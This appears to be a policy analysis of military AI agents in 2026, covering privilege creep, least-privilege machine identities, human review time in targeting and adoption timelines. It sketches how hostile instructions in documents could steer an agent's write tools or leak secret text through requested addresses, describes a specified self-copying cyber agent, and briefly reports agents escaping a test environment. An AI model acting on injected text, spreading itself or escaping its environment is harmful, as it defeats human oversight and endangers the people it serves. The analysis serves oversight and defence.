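Here "known" means the maker's documents or several separate accounts describe a feature. "Claimed" means officials or a vendor have described it but no outside source has confirmed it. "Unknown" means public accounts do not settle the point. For ECHOTRIBBLE, the labels apply only to what the Army asked companies to build.

| Agent | What can it read? | What can it change? | What starts it? | What does a person approve, and when? | Position |
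|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil agent | Uploaded files (known); which other systems (unknown) | Drafts (known); anything outside the portal (unknown) | Its user (known); a schedule (unknown) | The draft, before using it (claimed) | Advisory in nearly all the known examples |
| Thunderforge planning agent | Planning documents, but no live sensor data as of January 2026 (claimed) | Drafts, and runs in a simulator (claimed) | A planner's question (claimed) | The plan, when the commander chooses it (known) | Advisory, apart from the simulator |
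| Agent Network | Intelligence and operational systems, continuously (claimed) | Options for commanders (claimed); the tasks of sensors (unknown) | New data (claimed) | Every strike (claimed); the steps before it (unknown) | Advisory if the claims are complete |
| Task Force Lexington agent | Activity on the DODIN, the Pentagon's global network (claimed) | Reports (claimed); accounts, programs or settings (unknown) | A mission that people assign (claimed) | Each action, or each day's work (claims differ) | Advisory if it only reads |
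| ECHOTRIBBLE, as specified | Any network it enters (known) | Disables or deletes targets and copies itself (known) | Triggers that operators set (known) | The triggers, before launch (known); who signs off (unknown) | Operational |

Whether an agent is advisory or operational depends on what it can change, and the public record is weakest on this point. Officials have good reason to advertise how much an agent reads, because that makes it useful. They also have good reason not to disclose what it can change, since a list would show an enemy which agents to attack. But without that information, outsiders can't check whether an agent described as "advisory" is limited to giving advice.

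The GenAI.mil row describes a typical agent, but staff have built more than 100,000. If one in a thousand had a connector that could change another system, about 100 agents would have operational access, even though the typical agent would still write memos.

### How an agent's access grows

Few commanders would agree to an agent that orders fuel at night without asking anyone, but a headquarters could end up with one after a few small changes. Suppose the logistics officer who wanted to know which units were short of fuel starts with the safer kind of agent, which reads the reports and drafts requests.

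In the first week the agent runs under the officer's account, because that is the quickest way to give it the reports. That account can also file requests. The agent's instructions allow it only to draft them, but the logistics system would accept a request from the agent because it would arrive under the officer's name. An agent that runs under a person's account gets all of that person's permissions, including any kept from an earlier job. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* lists "privilege creep", the slow build-up of permissions, among the risks of agents.

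In the second month the officer asks for a connector to the delivery records, so that the agent stops requesting fuel for units that already have it. The officer then asks for email, so that the agent can query odd figures. Each connector is useful on its own, but any source might contain hostile instructions, and the agent might use any tool with write access to carry them out. An agent with *r* sources and *w* such tools therefore has *r × w* routes from hostile text to an action. With ten sources, adding a second such tool raises the number of routes from ten to 20, even though the administrator who approved it reviewed only one connector.

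Vendors have an interest in this kind of growth. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, columnist Joey Gagnard tells investors that the value lies in the "Action Layer", not the language model, and advises them to look for companies with the security credentials to connect to real data. Commanders are also looking for new uses. In *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI “Data Minutes” for Multi-Domain Missions*, Siegel reports that General Ronald Clark of US Army Pacific opens every commander's update with a "data minute" on generative or agentic AI.

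By the fourth month the officer is approving 40 requests every morning and hardly ever changing one, so the officer turns on a harness setting that approves a whole batch. One approval now covers many steps, some of which the agent will take hours later. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour of something happening that would have made the officer say no. The approval is still right 95% of the time after one hour, but only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵) after 15 hours, about the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run.

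Then the officer goes on leave and schedules the agent to run at five every morning. Nobody requests the individual runs any more, and the approval for them may be weeks old.

The administrator approved two connectors and the officer changed two settings, but no administrator decided to let an agent order fuel unsupervised. The model stayed the same throughout these months. A safety reviewer in the first week would have seen what looked like a harmless drafting tool.

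Some of this could already happen on GenAI.mil, if the Pentagon's edition has the connectors and schedules of Google's commercial product. ARCYBER, by contrast, expands its agents' powers deliberately, and its leaders meet daily to set the guardrails, according to DefenseScoop. That is a better process than the fuel officer's, because someone has to make the decision and can explain it later. It suits a small task force but would be hard to repeat for 100,000 agents.

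### Machine identities and least privilege

The fuel agent's trouble began with a borrowed account, so the obvious remedy is to give it its own. Machine identities and the rule of least privilege are both much older than AI agents. A machine identity is an account that belongs to a piece of software and has its own credentials, permissions and log entries. Least privilege means that an account should have only the permissions its task requires.

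The agent's own account could be far narrower than the officer's. It might read fuel levels and delivery records, and file requests up to a set quantity. S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a summary of the guidance from the six cyber agencies, describes controls that apply each time an agent does something sensitive. For the fuel agent they would work roughly like this:

1. The agent proves cryptographically that it is running the code its owners expect, so an altered copy fails.
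2. It asks for a credential at the moment it needs one, and an administrator would normally set that credential to expire soon afterwards.
3. The logistics system checks the agent's identity and permissions there and then, and doesn't rely on a check from the day of installation.
4. The system accepts or refuses the request and records the agent's name.

The repeated checks matter because permissions that someone evaluated only at deployment are, in S2i2's phrase, "stale by the second tool call".

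NSA (2026) announced joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems on 30 April 2026. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, followed on 1 May and named "accountability gaps" among the risks. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), highlights the advice to begin with lower-risk tasks and expand the agent's role in stages. Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, wants every agent to have a human owner who approves which systems it may access. That is sensible, but military staff change posts often, and a popular agent will outlast its builder's assignment. Someone else would have to become its owner, or an administrator would have to switch it off.

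Official work on human accounts is further along. Under a memorandum of 19 December 2025, the Pentagon is replacing the paper form staff use to request access to a system with an automated process. *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026), from the Pentagon's chief information officer (DoW CIO), describes the new process. The last phase runs to September 2027, according to an implementation guide from the same office. The change is part of a move to "zero trust", a design in which a network checks every request, even from users already inside it. *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) gives fiscal year 2027 as the deadline for reaching the Pentagon's target level.

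Giving people access faster also gives faster access to any agent that uses their accounts, but an automated process could remove old permissions promptly, which paper forms never did. NSA's *User Pillar*, part of its zero-trust guidance, starts with an inventory of user accounts. The equivalent for agents would be a list of each one's owner, permissions and last use. *Identity Centric Warfare*, an essay in the Marine Corps Association's professional journal, argues that identity management should cover agents and other "non-person entities" as well as people.

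Douglas Cossa, the intelligence agencies' chief information officer, said in 2026 that the government has no unified system for identifying software such as autonomous bots across agencies, according to Breaking Defense (2026). He wants something like a digital birth certificate for AI agents that would be used to decide what each may do. His office has invested in an identity service and plans to begin pilots. Hayes (2026) quotes Cossa as saying that AI has "completely spun Zero Trust on its head", because agents need wide access to be useful and older security models are designed to restrict access.

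The conflict that Cossa describes affects some agents more than others. Least privilege is easy to apply when people can list a task's steps in advance. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* reports that the Army required a zero-trust model and an automatic audit trail for Project Griffin, whose defensive agents would have only a short list of functions. A Lexington agent has a work role, which also comes with a list. Agent Network's agents scan intelligence and operational systems continuously, so the narrowest permissions that let them do their job may still be very broad, though administrators could give them almost no write access.

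ECHOTRIBBLE would escape most of these controls. The Army's slides for vendors include a scenario in which the agent starts on one laptop, finds other targets on its own, then builds copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC, according to Help Net Security. Each copy would be new software that nobody had inspected, on a network whose accounts the enemy controls. Tom's Hardware reports that ARCYBER and the Army's innovation centre set the rules of engagement while outside companies design the software. The Army could therefore require limits to be built into the agent before launch.

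In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) call the gap between what agents can do and the means of governing them a "control deficit". The four researchers work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, though their views are their own. They argue that technical weaknesses, operators' distrust, missing rules and the risk of escalation reinforce one another, so it is hard to fix any of them alone. They also see an imbalance between attack and defence, because one person with little equipment can deploy an attacking agent, whereas a defending agent needs integration, validation and coordination across an organisation. Defenders might therefore feel pressed to skip some of that work.

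The analysis comes from three months of weekly expert discussions and doesn't measure the deficit. Machine identity looks like a partial exception. An administrator can already give an agent an account with narrow permissions without anyone understanding how its model reasons, and those limits apply even if the agent behaves badly.

### How long a person has to approve a target

Narrow accounts limit what an agent can do, and commands rely on human approval to catch its mistakes within those limits. The strikes on Iran give some idea of how much time people might have for this review. One reviewer working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each of the first day's 1,000 targets, and an average of 4.2 minutes for each of the 13,000 targets in the whole 38-day campaign.

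These are not measured review times, because the US military did not rely on a single reviewer who never slept. A fuller formula is:

*minutes per check = (reviewers on duty × minutes available) / (targets × checks per target)*

| Assumption | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 13,000 targets in 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no breaks | 86 seconds | 4.2 minutes |
| 20 reviewers on duty at all times | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |
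| The same 20, with three people checking each target in turn | 10 minutes | 28 minutes |
| The same, with half their time going to other work | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

The figure of 20 reviewers is an assumption, and other facts would change the result further. Reviewers spend time on candidates they reject, so if they rejected half of them, they would have half as long to check each one. A commander might also approve a base with 30 separate aim points as one decision, which would leave more time for that decision.

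Preparation probably matters most. Militaries build lists of fixed targets long before a war, so an analyst may have spent days on a missile factory that appears in the first day's total. If 800 of the 1,000 targets had come from such a list, the 20 reviewers could have given each of the other 200 a single 144-minute check. But old work goes out of date, as the reported cause of the school strike shows. Reviewers would have needed to look at least briefly at the 800 to confirm that the buildings still had the same use, and that step is easy to skip on a busy day.

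Klippenstein argues in *Death by A.I* that pressure for speed always erodes human control. In his account, the military introduces a system with a human in the loop, the speed of operations makes the human a bottleneck, and approval becomes like the "Agree to terms" button that most people click without thinking. He cites earlier promises about drones but no measurements. The sequence is plausible and fits the account of the officer who described rapidly accepting Maven's suggestions, but one account doesn't show how often this happens.

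The Pentagon could measure how quickly users review targets. Maven is software, so it probably records when a user opens a target and when the user approves it. The median time between the two and the share of targets that reviewers rejected would be much better evidence than dividing totals by hours. A rejection rate near zero would be worrying unless the suggestions were nearly perfect.

### The assurance that a person decides every strike

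On 11 March 2026, when the US count of targets struck in Iran had reached 5,500, Adm. Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, according to CSET.

The best version of this argument is about dividing labour. Software does the searching and sorting, which people do slowly, and leaves a commander to weigh the results because software does that badly. A commander who receives the picture in an hour instead of two days has fresher information and could use the saved time to think. The commander can also reject a proposed action and is accountable for approving one, whereas an agent cannot be court-martialled. If the saved time went into the decision, faster tools would improve human control.

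No public account describes a model that orders a strike, so the assurance holds, but it covers only strikes. Of the five agents, only Agent Network has much to do with them. An agent could lock an account, redirect a drone or order a convoy's fuel without approval, and the assurance would still be true. A Pentagon official gave Bloomberg a slightly broader promise, reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which leaves open who decides what is critical.

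US targeting doctrine also points towards less human approval. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its official procedures for choosing targets without announcing it. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reports that the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The text also says that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns against over-reliance on AI and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. A Joint Staff spokesperson quoted by NDTV said the revision came from a process of several years that drew on exercises and wargames, so it is probably not a hasty reaction to Iran.

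The doctrine's description of "human in the loop" depends on who *initiates* an action, while the more common definition depends on who *approves* it. If an agent spots a launcher, proposes a strike and waits for an officer to approve it, the human is in the loop by the common definition but arguably not by the doctrine's. Two officials could therefore honestly disagree about whether the same system has a human in the loop.

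The existing policy on autonomous weapons doesn't settle the matter. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but lets the people applying it decide what is appropriate. The 2023 version also exempts cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy.

Officers must also feel free to reject an AI's advice. Gagnard asks what happens when a commander ignores that advice and then loses. Punishing the commander would teach other officers to follow the AI. An army that wants human approval to be a real check would have to protect officers who reject a suggestion and turn out to be wrong, which is harder than writing a rule that a person must click to approve.

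### The argument that approval comes too late

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (April 2026), Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo argues that a person can approve every strike and still have little influence on the outcome. The paper concerns agents that combine drone video, radar, intercepted messages and reports into one picture for commanders. She identifies four features that make language-model agents good at this job, and thinks the same features reduce people's role.

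An agent takes initiative when it decides whether its evidence is good enough, whether to send another sensor, and whether to consult a person. A programmer can write a rule about when to ask, but a language model will interpret the rule. The agent also interprets the evidence. If a drone shows four vehicles and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number, the agent may treat the mismatch as a clue. It breaks a commander's order into smaller goals and reorders them when circumstances change, which partly changes the meaning of the order. It may also rate a quiet sector as dangerous because it remembers a similar pattern before an ambush, so it may give different answers in two cases that look identical to an officer.

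In her example, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which one. The agent finds that three cameras picked up a bit of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and it names a truck. Earlier software would have needed someone to plan that search in advance. The example shows why a commander would want such an agent and why nobody could say beforehand what it would look for.

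From there the argument runs in four steps:

1. Almost every proposal for governing military AI requires human judgement, whether for safety, responsibility, dignity or stable institutions.
2. Whatever the reason, there is a minimum. The person's judgement must be part of an ordinary explanation of why the strike hit this target and not another.
3. The mission's aims and the choice and reading of the data provide most of that explanation.
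4. If an agent interpreted the aims and chose and read the data, the person who approved the strike falls below the minimum.

Davidovic supports the claim about data with a comparison. In it, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone like the suspect was nearby and that the suspect owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. People would explain the mistake by pointing to the officer's omission, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

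She also argues that developers and monitors can't supply the human judgement behind a strike. Developers exercise judgement when they build and test an agent, but she thinks their intentions are too far from a particular strike to explain it, since the agent changes its plan as it goes. A person monitoring the agent couldn't follow its work in real time without a second agent, and would then be judging whether the machines were working properly, not whether the truck was a target.

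One objection is that staffs and analysts have always selected what reaches commanders, and nobody concluded that this made a general's decision meaningless. Davidovic could answer that an analyst is a person whose judgement still belongs in the explanation, as the police officer's does. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can question an agent's selection as they could an analyst's. A log of what the agent discarded would help, and Gagnard wants the Pentagon to require software that records why it preferred one course of action. But a language model's written explanation may not match what produced its choice.

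Her argument fits some of the five agents much better than others. On GenAI.mil the user starts the agent and usually supplies the files, so a person has already chosen much of the evidence. Agent Network, as the Department of War describes it, would read widely without being asked and offer finished options, which is close to the case she has in mind. She concedes that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed, and that no public evidence shows a language model at the centre of Anduril's Lattice, her main example. The paper is a strong warning about a design, but it doesn't establish what happened in Iran.

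An experiment could test how much the agent's selection of options matters. One group of officers would get the agent's three options, and another would get the raw reports the agent used and enough time to work through them. If the two groups nearly always choose the same target, the agent isn't displacing much judgement. If they often differ, the officers with the options are mostly approving the agent's choice.

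Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She proposes that governments rely less on human sign-off, develop new tests that include people and machines working together, build parts of the control software that no language model interprets, and limit how far a person's judgement may be from the result. The control software proposal is the easiest to act on. For example, a least-privilege account can withhold a firing tool, so the agent can't use it even if it reinterprets an instruction not to fire.

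### The case that wide reading is still only advice

The Pentagon's description of Agent Network assumes that agents remain advisers no matter how much they scan, as long as people take the actions. The distinction between advisory presence and operational access supports this. An agent with only read access can't delete a file, move a unit or fire a weapon, however many databases it searches. If influence counted as operational access, a persuasive intelligence memo would qualify too, and the term would cover nearly everything in a headquarters. Administrators can also confirm in minutes that an account is read-only, but it is hard to check how much an officer relied on a summary.

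Read access can also let an agent act, as when a search sends a drone to take a new picture. The agent Davidovic describes sends another sensor when it isn't confident, which is a large part of why she expects militaries to want such agents. But the drone's flight burns fuel, leaves the area it was watching unobserved and may alert the people below.

An agent that only reads can also leak information. If it can fetch pages from an outside network, hostile instructions in a document could make it put secret text into the address it requests, and whoever runs that site would receive the text. The danger is much smaller on a closed classified network. A more ordinary problem is that the agent may be using the account of an officer who has permission to do much more than read.

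Where none of this applies, a system that only reads is advisory, and that covers the planning agents apart from their simulator runs. Such a system can still cause harm. Agent Network could have only advisory permissions and still determine which three options a tired duty officer sees, which is Davidovic's complaint.

The Pentagon could settle the narrower question by showing Congress, in secret if necessary, a list of the tools that Agent Network's agents can call and the accounts they use. If nothing on the list directs a sensor, sends data outside or starts another program, officials are right to call the agents advisers.

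## How fast the change is happening

Getting an AI agent onto a military network takes months, and the wait differs between offices, targeting cells and cyber commands. Once the agent is there, an administrator can change its permissions in an afternoon.

The table below places each step at one of five stages. A system is *announced* when officials have described it in public, *funded* when a contract or budget pays for it, *piloted* when some staff are trying it, *accredited* when security authorities have cleared it for a network, and *in daily use* when officials say staff use it in their regular work.

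| Date | Setting | Step | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Planning | Scale AI wins the Thunderforge contract | Funded |
| Spring 2025 | Targeting | NATO buys its version of Maven | Funded |
| Mid-2025 | Office | Pentagon offers four AI companies up to $800 million | Funded |
| August 2025 | Targeting | NATO staff start training on Maven | Piloted |
| 9 December 2025 | Office | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini | Accredited |
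| 9 January 2026 | All | AI strategy names seven projects | Announced |
| January 2026 | Planning | Two commands test Thunderforge | Piloted |
| Early February 2026 | Office | GenAI.mil passes a million users | In daily use |
| From February 2026 | Targeting | Maven supports the air campaign against Iran | In daily use |
| 10 March 2026 | Office | Agent Designer opens to all staff | Announced |
| Mid-April 2026 | Office | Staff run thousands of agents on GenAI.mil | In daily use |
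| April 2026 | Cyber | ARCYBER sets up Task Force Lexington | Piloted |
| 1 May 2026 | Classified networks | Eight companies agree to supply AI | Announced |
| 22 June 2026 | Targeting | NATO's Maven is ready for secret work | Accredited |
| 25 June 2026 | Targeting | Pentagon launches Agent Network | Announced |
| 16 July 2026 | Cyber | Army seeks companies for ECHOTRIBBLE | Announced |
| 19 August 2026 | Cyber | ARCYBER reveals daily searches by agentic teams | In daily use |
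| 31 August 2026 | Office | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil | Accredited |
| 30 September 2026 | Drones | Hegseth proposes an Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced |
| 5 October 2026 | Office | Feinberg orders a trial of automated classification | Announced |
| Late October 2026 | Cyber | Army picks two companies for Project Griffin | Funded |
| 30 November 2026 | Drones | Memo sets dates for the new command | Announced |

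Four rows in the table describe tools in daily use, but GenAI.mil began as a chat assistant and Maven is mostly ordinary software for combining data. Agents themselves have reached daily use in two places: among the staff who build them on GenAI.mil and in ARCYBER's searches for intruders.

### From announcement to use

| System | Starting point | First known use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office agents on GenAI.mil | Mid-2025, money for AI companies | March 2026 | About 8 months |
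| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | December 2025, promised "soon" | 31 August 2026 | Nearly 9 months |
| Claude in targeting | November 2024, announced | Iran campaign, early 2026 | 15 months at most |
| Agent Network | 9 January 2026, named in the strategy | None known | Nearly 11 months so far |
| ARCYBER's hunting agents | April 2026, task force set up | August 2026 | 4 months at most |
| Project Griffin | 27 April 2026, tabletop exercise | None known | 7 months so far |

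The Pentagon announced GenAI.mil and opened it on the same day, but the funding is a fairer starting point for measuring how quickly office agents arrived. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* links the $800 million that went to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Counting from that month, office agents took about eight months. ChatGPT took even longer from the day officials promised it, as Vincent noted when it arrived.

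The change in targeting took at most 15 months, since analysts may have used Claude on classified networks well before the war. Agent Network launched 167 days after the strategy, and no command has since announced using it in operations.

In the cyber case, by contrast, the work began before the announcement. Task Force Lexington had been at work for about four months when its commander revealed it, so measuring from the announcement would give a time of zero.

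The start dates are therefore the weakest part of these figures, and "use" is nearly as weak. Nearly everything known about ARCYBER's agents comes from its commander, Lt. Gen. Eubank. Officials have not said when an agent first ran on a secret network or first changed a setting on a live one. Those two events matter most for operational access, and without dates for them, the pace of change there can't be measured.

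### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026, and the department published it three days later. The strategy orders the military to become "AI-first" and names seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and monthly reports to the deputy secretary (Department of War, 2026).

| Project | Aim | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair elite units with technology companies to try new ways of fighting | Drone trial in January, second planned for June |
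| Agent Network | Agents for battle management and decision support | Launched in June |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation with AI | Under way by May, with DARPA |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence on enemy weapons into new weapons "in hours not years" | Under way by May |
| Project Grant | Replace fixed deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Under way by May |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models for three million people, at all classification levels | In daily use on unclassified networks |
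| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying office agents | Under way by May |

Stanley told Congress in May that his office had launched all seven projects, though in several cases that may mean little more than a leader and a plan. Swarm Forge has at least held a physical trial, in which troops in Florida flew four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, according to *Agent Network*, an article by Potomac Officers Club, a company that runs events for defence contractors. GenAI.mil, the only one of the seven in mass use, opened a month before the strategy existed.

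The CDAO's phrase about Agent Network, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", comes from this memo. It could mean that agents support people's decisions at every stage or that they carry out some of the stages. The preceding words, "AI agent development and experimentation" for battle management and decision support, favour the first meaning. But the public part of the memo sets no rule on which of an agent's actions a person must approve. It does tell staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend. That sentence does not distinguish minor failures of alignment, such as an agent ordering fuel nobody needs, from serious ones.

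The deadlines run from the date of the memo:

| Due in 2026 | Task | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Every service, command and agency names three projects to follow the seven | Probably in part; Stanley said in May that some were under way |
| 8 February | Service chiefs and commanders appoint AI leads; the services hand over lists of their data | Unknown |
| 10 March | Each part of the department submits a plan for hiring AI staff | Unknown |
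| 9 April | The CDAO sets benchmarks for models' objectivity | Unknown |
| 8 July | AI contracts allow "any lawful use" | In part; the May agreements cover "lawful operational use" |
| 9 July | Users demonstrate each project | Yes for GenAI.mil, probably for Swarm Forge, unclear for the rest |
| Always | New models reach the force within 30 days of public release | Not on ChatGPT's first arrival |

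Agent Network launched two weeks before the July deadline. The project seems to have hurried to meet it, though the launch announcement doesn't mention any demonstration by users.

The 30-day rule for new models is the most ambitious. It could work when a company is updating a product already on the network, but first installations have so far taken much longer.

Hegseth also gave the CDAO 30 days to define measures of how fast the projects deploy, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Under the strategy, funding for AI efforts will depend mainly on usage and "mission impact." Usage is much easier to measure than impact, so project leaders have a strong reason to publish large usage figures.

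### What sets the pace

Accreditation accounts for much of the wait for ChatGPT. Work on a version for sensitive unclassified data began in February. In June an OpenAI official expected it in "early July", but it arrived on 31 August. A former defence official told Nextgov that preparing a model is "arduous". DISA builds an environment separate from the commercial product, with its own computing power, user records and data, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

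The strategy lists authorisations to operate, the formal permissions to run software on a military network, among the "blockers" to remove. It creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon is also piloting agents that do the paperwork for these authorisations. Automating the forms seems sensible, because few people read hundreds of pages of compliance text closely. But shortening the NSA's search for escape routes would be unwise, given that OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July.

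Change is slower still on secret networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced on 1 May that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Part of the agreement covers computing infrastructure rather than new models, because NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly rent out computing power.

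*DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) reported that it was unclear when the models would be available, and the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, noted that officials gave little detail on how the military would use them. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, raised a similar concern about what Congress and the public learn about the tools' use. On 30 June, Stanley had said the department was still "looking at" taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, while Edwards' article reported that the companies' tools were already running at Levels 6 and 7. Both statements can be true if those tools run on classified networks outside GenAI.mil, but neither gives a date.

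NATO cleared Maven for real missions on its classified network a little over a year after buying it. It probably helped a good deal that NATO had only one product to assess and that Palantir had already built it for the United States.

Data integration costs far more than the agents. In July the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for the War Data Platform, which makes military data available to other software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The order covers data operations, connecting tools, security and a help desk. It is about six times CYBERCOM's AI budget request for 2027 and more than 300 times the value of the Griffin contracts.

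Stanley told Congress that the best vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" of slides and separate screens, and the same is true of agents. The strategy tries to speed up integration by giving any office that refuses a CDAO data request seven days to justify itself. Faster integration also widens what agents can reach, so the people who connect the data will decide much of what agents can access in operations before anyone deploys them.

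Training has hardly kept up with use. Stanley reported in May that GenAI.mil had trained more than 30,000 people, about one in 40 of its users at the time. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, describes a task force that sends experts to units instead, but a small team can visit only a limited number of units a year.

**Money** moves faster than it used to, at least in small amounts. Stanley said his office had cut the time to award one flexible type of contract from years to as little as 45 days. Computing power is harder to hurry. He described a plan for three sizes of military data centre:

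- National centres of at least 100 megawatts would train the largest models on secret data.
- Regional centres of at least ten megawatts would adapt models for particular commands, for example to local dialects in intercepted messages.
- Portable units of up to one megawatt would go to the front and keep working without a connection.

Such centres normally take three to five years to build. In the meantime, the Pentagon intends to use companies' existing capacity, so the military's pace depends on how much they can spare.

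Suppliers can also slow the change. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws because the company insisted on limits to the military's use of its models, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A California court threw out one designation in August, a Washington, D.C., appeals court upheld the other in September, and by November the government was opposing Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

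**Pressure from adversaries** pushes toward faster adoption. The strategy calls military AI a race and tells staff that "speed wins". Stanley's evidence for the race is mostly about infrastructure. He cited estimates that the Chinese state has put $150–300 billion into the energy and computing behind AI, and said that Iran had aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

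Hostile agents create the strongest pressure for speed in cyber operations, where defenders have little choice but to respond quickly to an attack that changes every few seconds. No comparable attack forces a headquarters to write after-action reports faster, so talk of a "race" in office work is mostly a management slogan. Targeting falls somewhere between the two, because a faster staff has a better chance of hitting a launcher that moves every hour.

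### What the autumn changed

The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) notes that the order defines the new term as covering exactly the technologies that the law already calls AI. Existing programmes and contracts continue, and the rules on security, acquisition and responsible use stay the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

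When the office took its new name, Stanley, who still leads it, said that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes". That is true of Maven, but Thunderforge is a prototype, and the Pentagon had ordered the classification trial only the month before.

An earlier move, in August 2025, probably mattered more. The office stopped reporting to the deputy secretary and began reporting to Emil Michael's research and engineering office, which some analysts feared would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, its acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had let the office move "much more quickly". GenAI.mil and Agent Designer both came after the move, which supports his claim, though Michael's own enthusiasm may explain them.

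The new name came with a redesigned website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts urged the office to publish as much as the CDAO used to. Several dates in the timeline came from official pages, so if the office published less, the pace of change would be harder to measure over the next two years than over the last two.

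Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would gather the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with some of the powers of a separate service. Despite its name, it has little to do with staff or cyber agents. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for a first working version and a deadline of 7 January to send the President a choice of commander.

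Creating the command requires an act of Congress, usually as part of the annual defence authorisation law. The planners' memo of 30 November gave them until the end of December to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress. If legislation does not come, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. A command set up that way could start work on time, but its authority would depend on whoever is defence secretary.

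The summer's incidents with escaped agents did not stop the most closely related military programmes. The Army published its request for Griffin's defensive agents in August, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and chose the winners in October. ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil 13 days after OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training. The pause applied to newer models, so it gave the Pentagon no direct reason to wait. ChatGPT had already missed its early July launch date on the platform before the break-in.

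### Whether this is fast

The change is fast by the Pentagon's own standards. Stanley describes Maven as a seven-year journey, and blames the older way of buying software for programmes that were obsolete by the time they were delivered. GenAI.mil reached a million users in two months. ARCYBER had agents hunting for threats on live networks within four months of setting up a task force, and Griffin went from a tabletop exercise to signed contracts in six months. Maven's user numbers doubled during 2026.

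The models are improving even faster. Several recent estimates suggest that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, by the time a model reaches a military network after nine months, newer ones could handle tasks nearly five times as long. The military can therefore speed up a great deal and still fall further behind the models on sale, which is the best argument for the 30-day rule.

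The same projects can also be used to argue that announcements run ahead of use. Agent Network has a strategy and two contractors and has been launched, but it still has no known user in the field. The May agreements came without a start date. The official count of agents on GenAI.mil was 100,000 in April, "hundreds of thousands" on 1 May and 60,000 in Stanley's testimony two weeks later. The last figure may cover only agents that staff deployed, which would mean that a large share of the others were never more than drafts.

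BGR reports that some early users in the military also had doubts about GenAI.mil. They saw it as an office tool for memos and slides, and asked what it added to older military chat tools such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. One defence official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products", meaning products that don't connect to one another. If that was still true after Agent Designer arrived, it would limit agents far more than a lack of enthusiasm would, because an agent that can't reach other systems can only produce text.

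The second case is stronger for agents that change things. Access to models spread quickly, through a web page that three million people could open on the day it launched. But the agents in daily use mostly write drafts or search logs under supervision, and those designed to act by themselves, such as IRON and ECHOTRIBBLE, are at the contract or shortlist stage.

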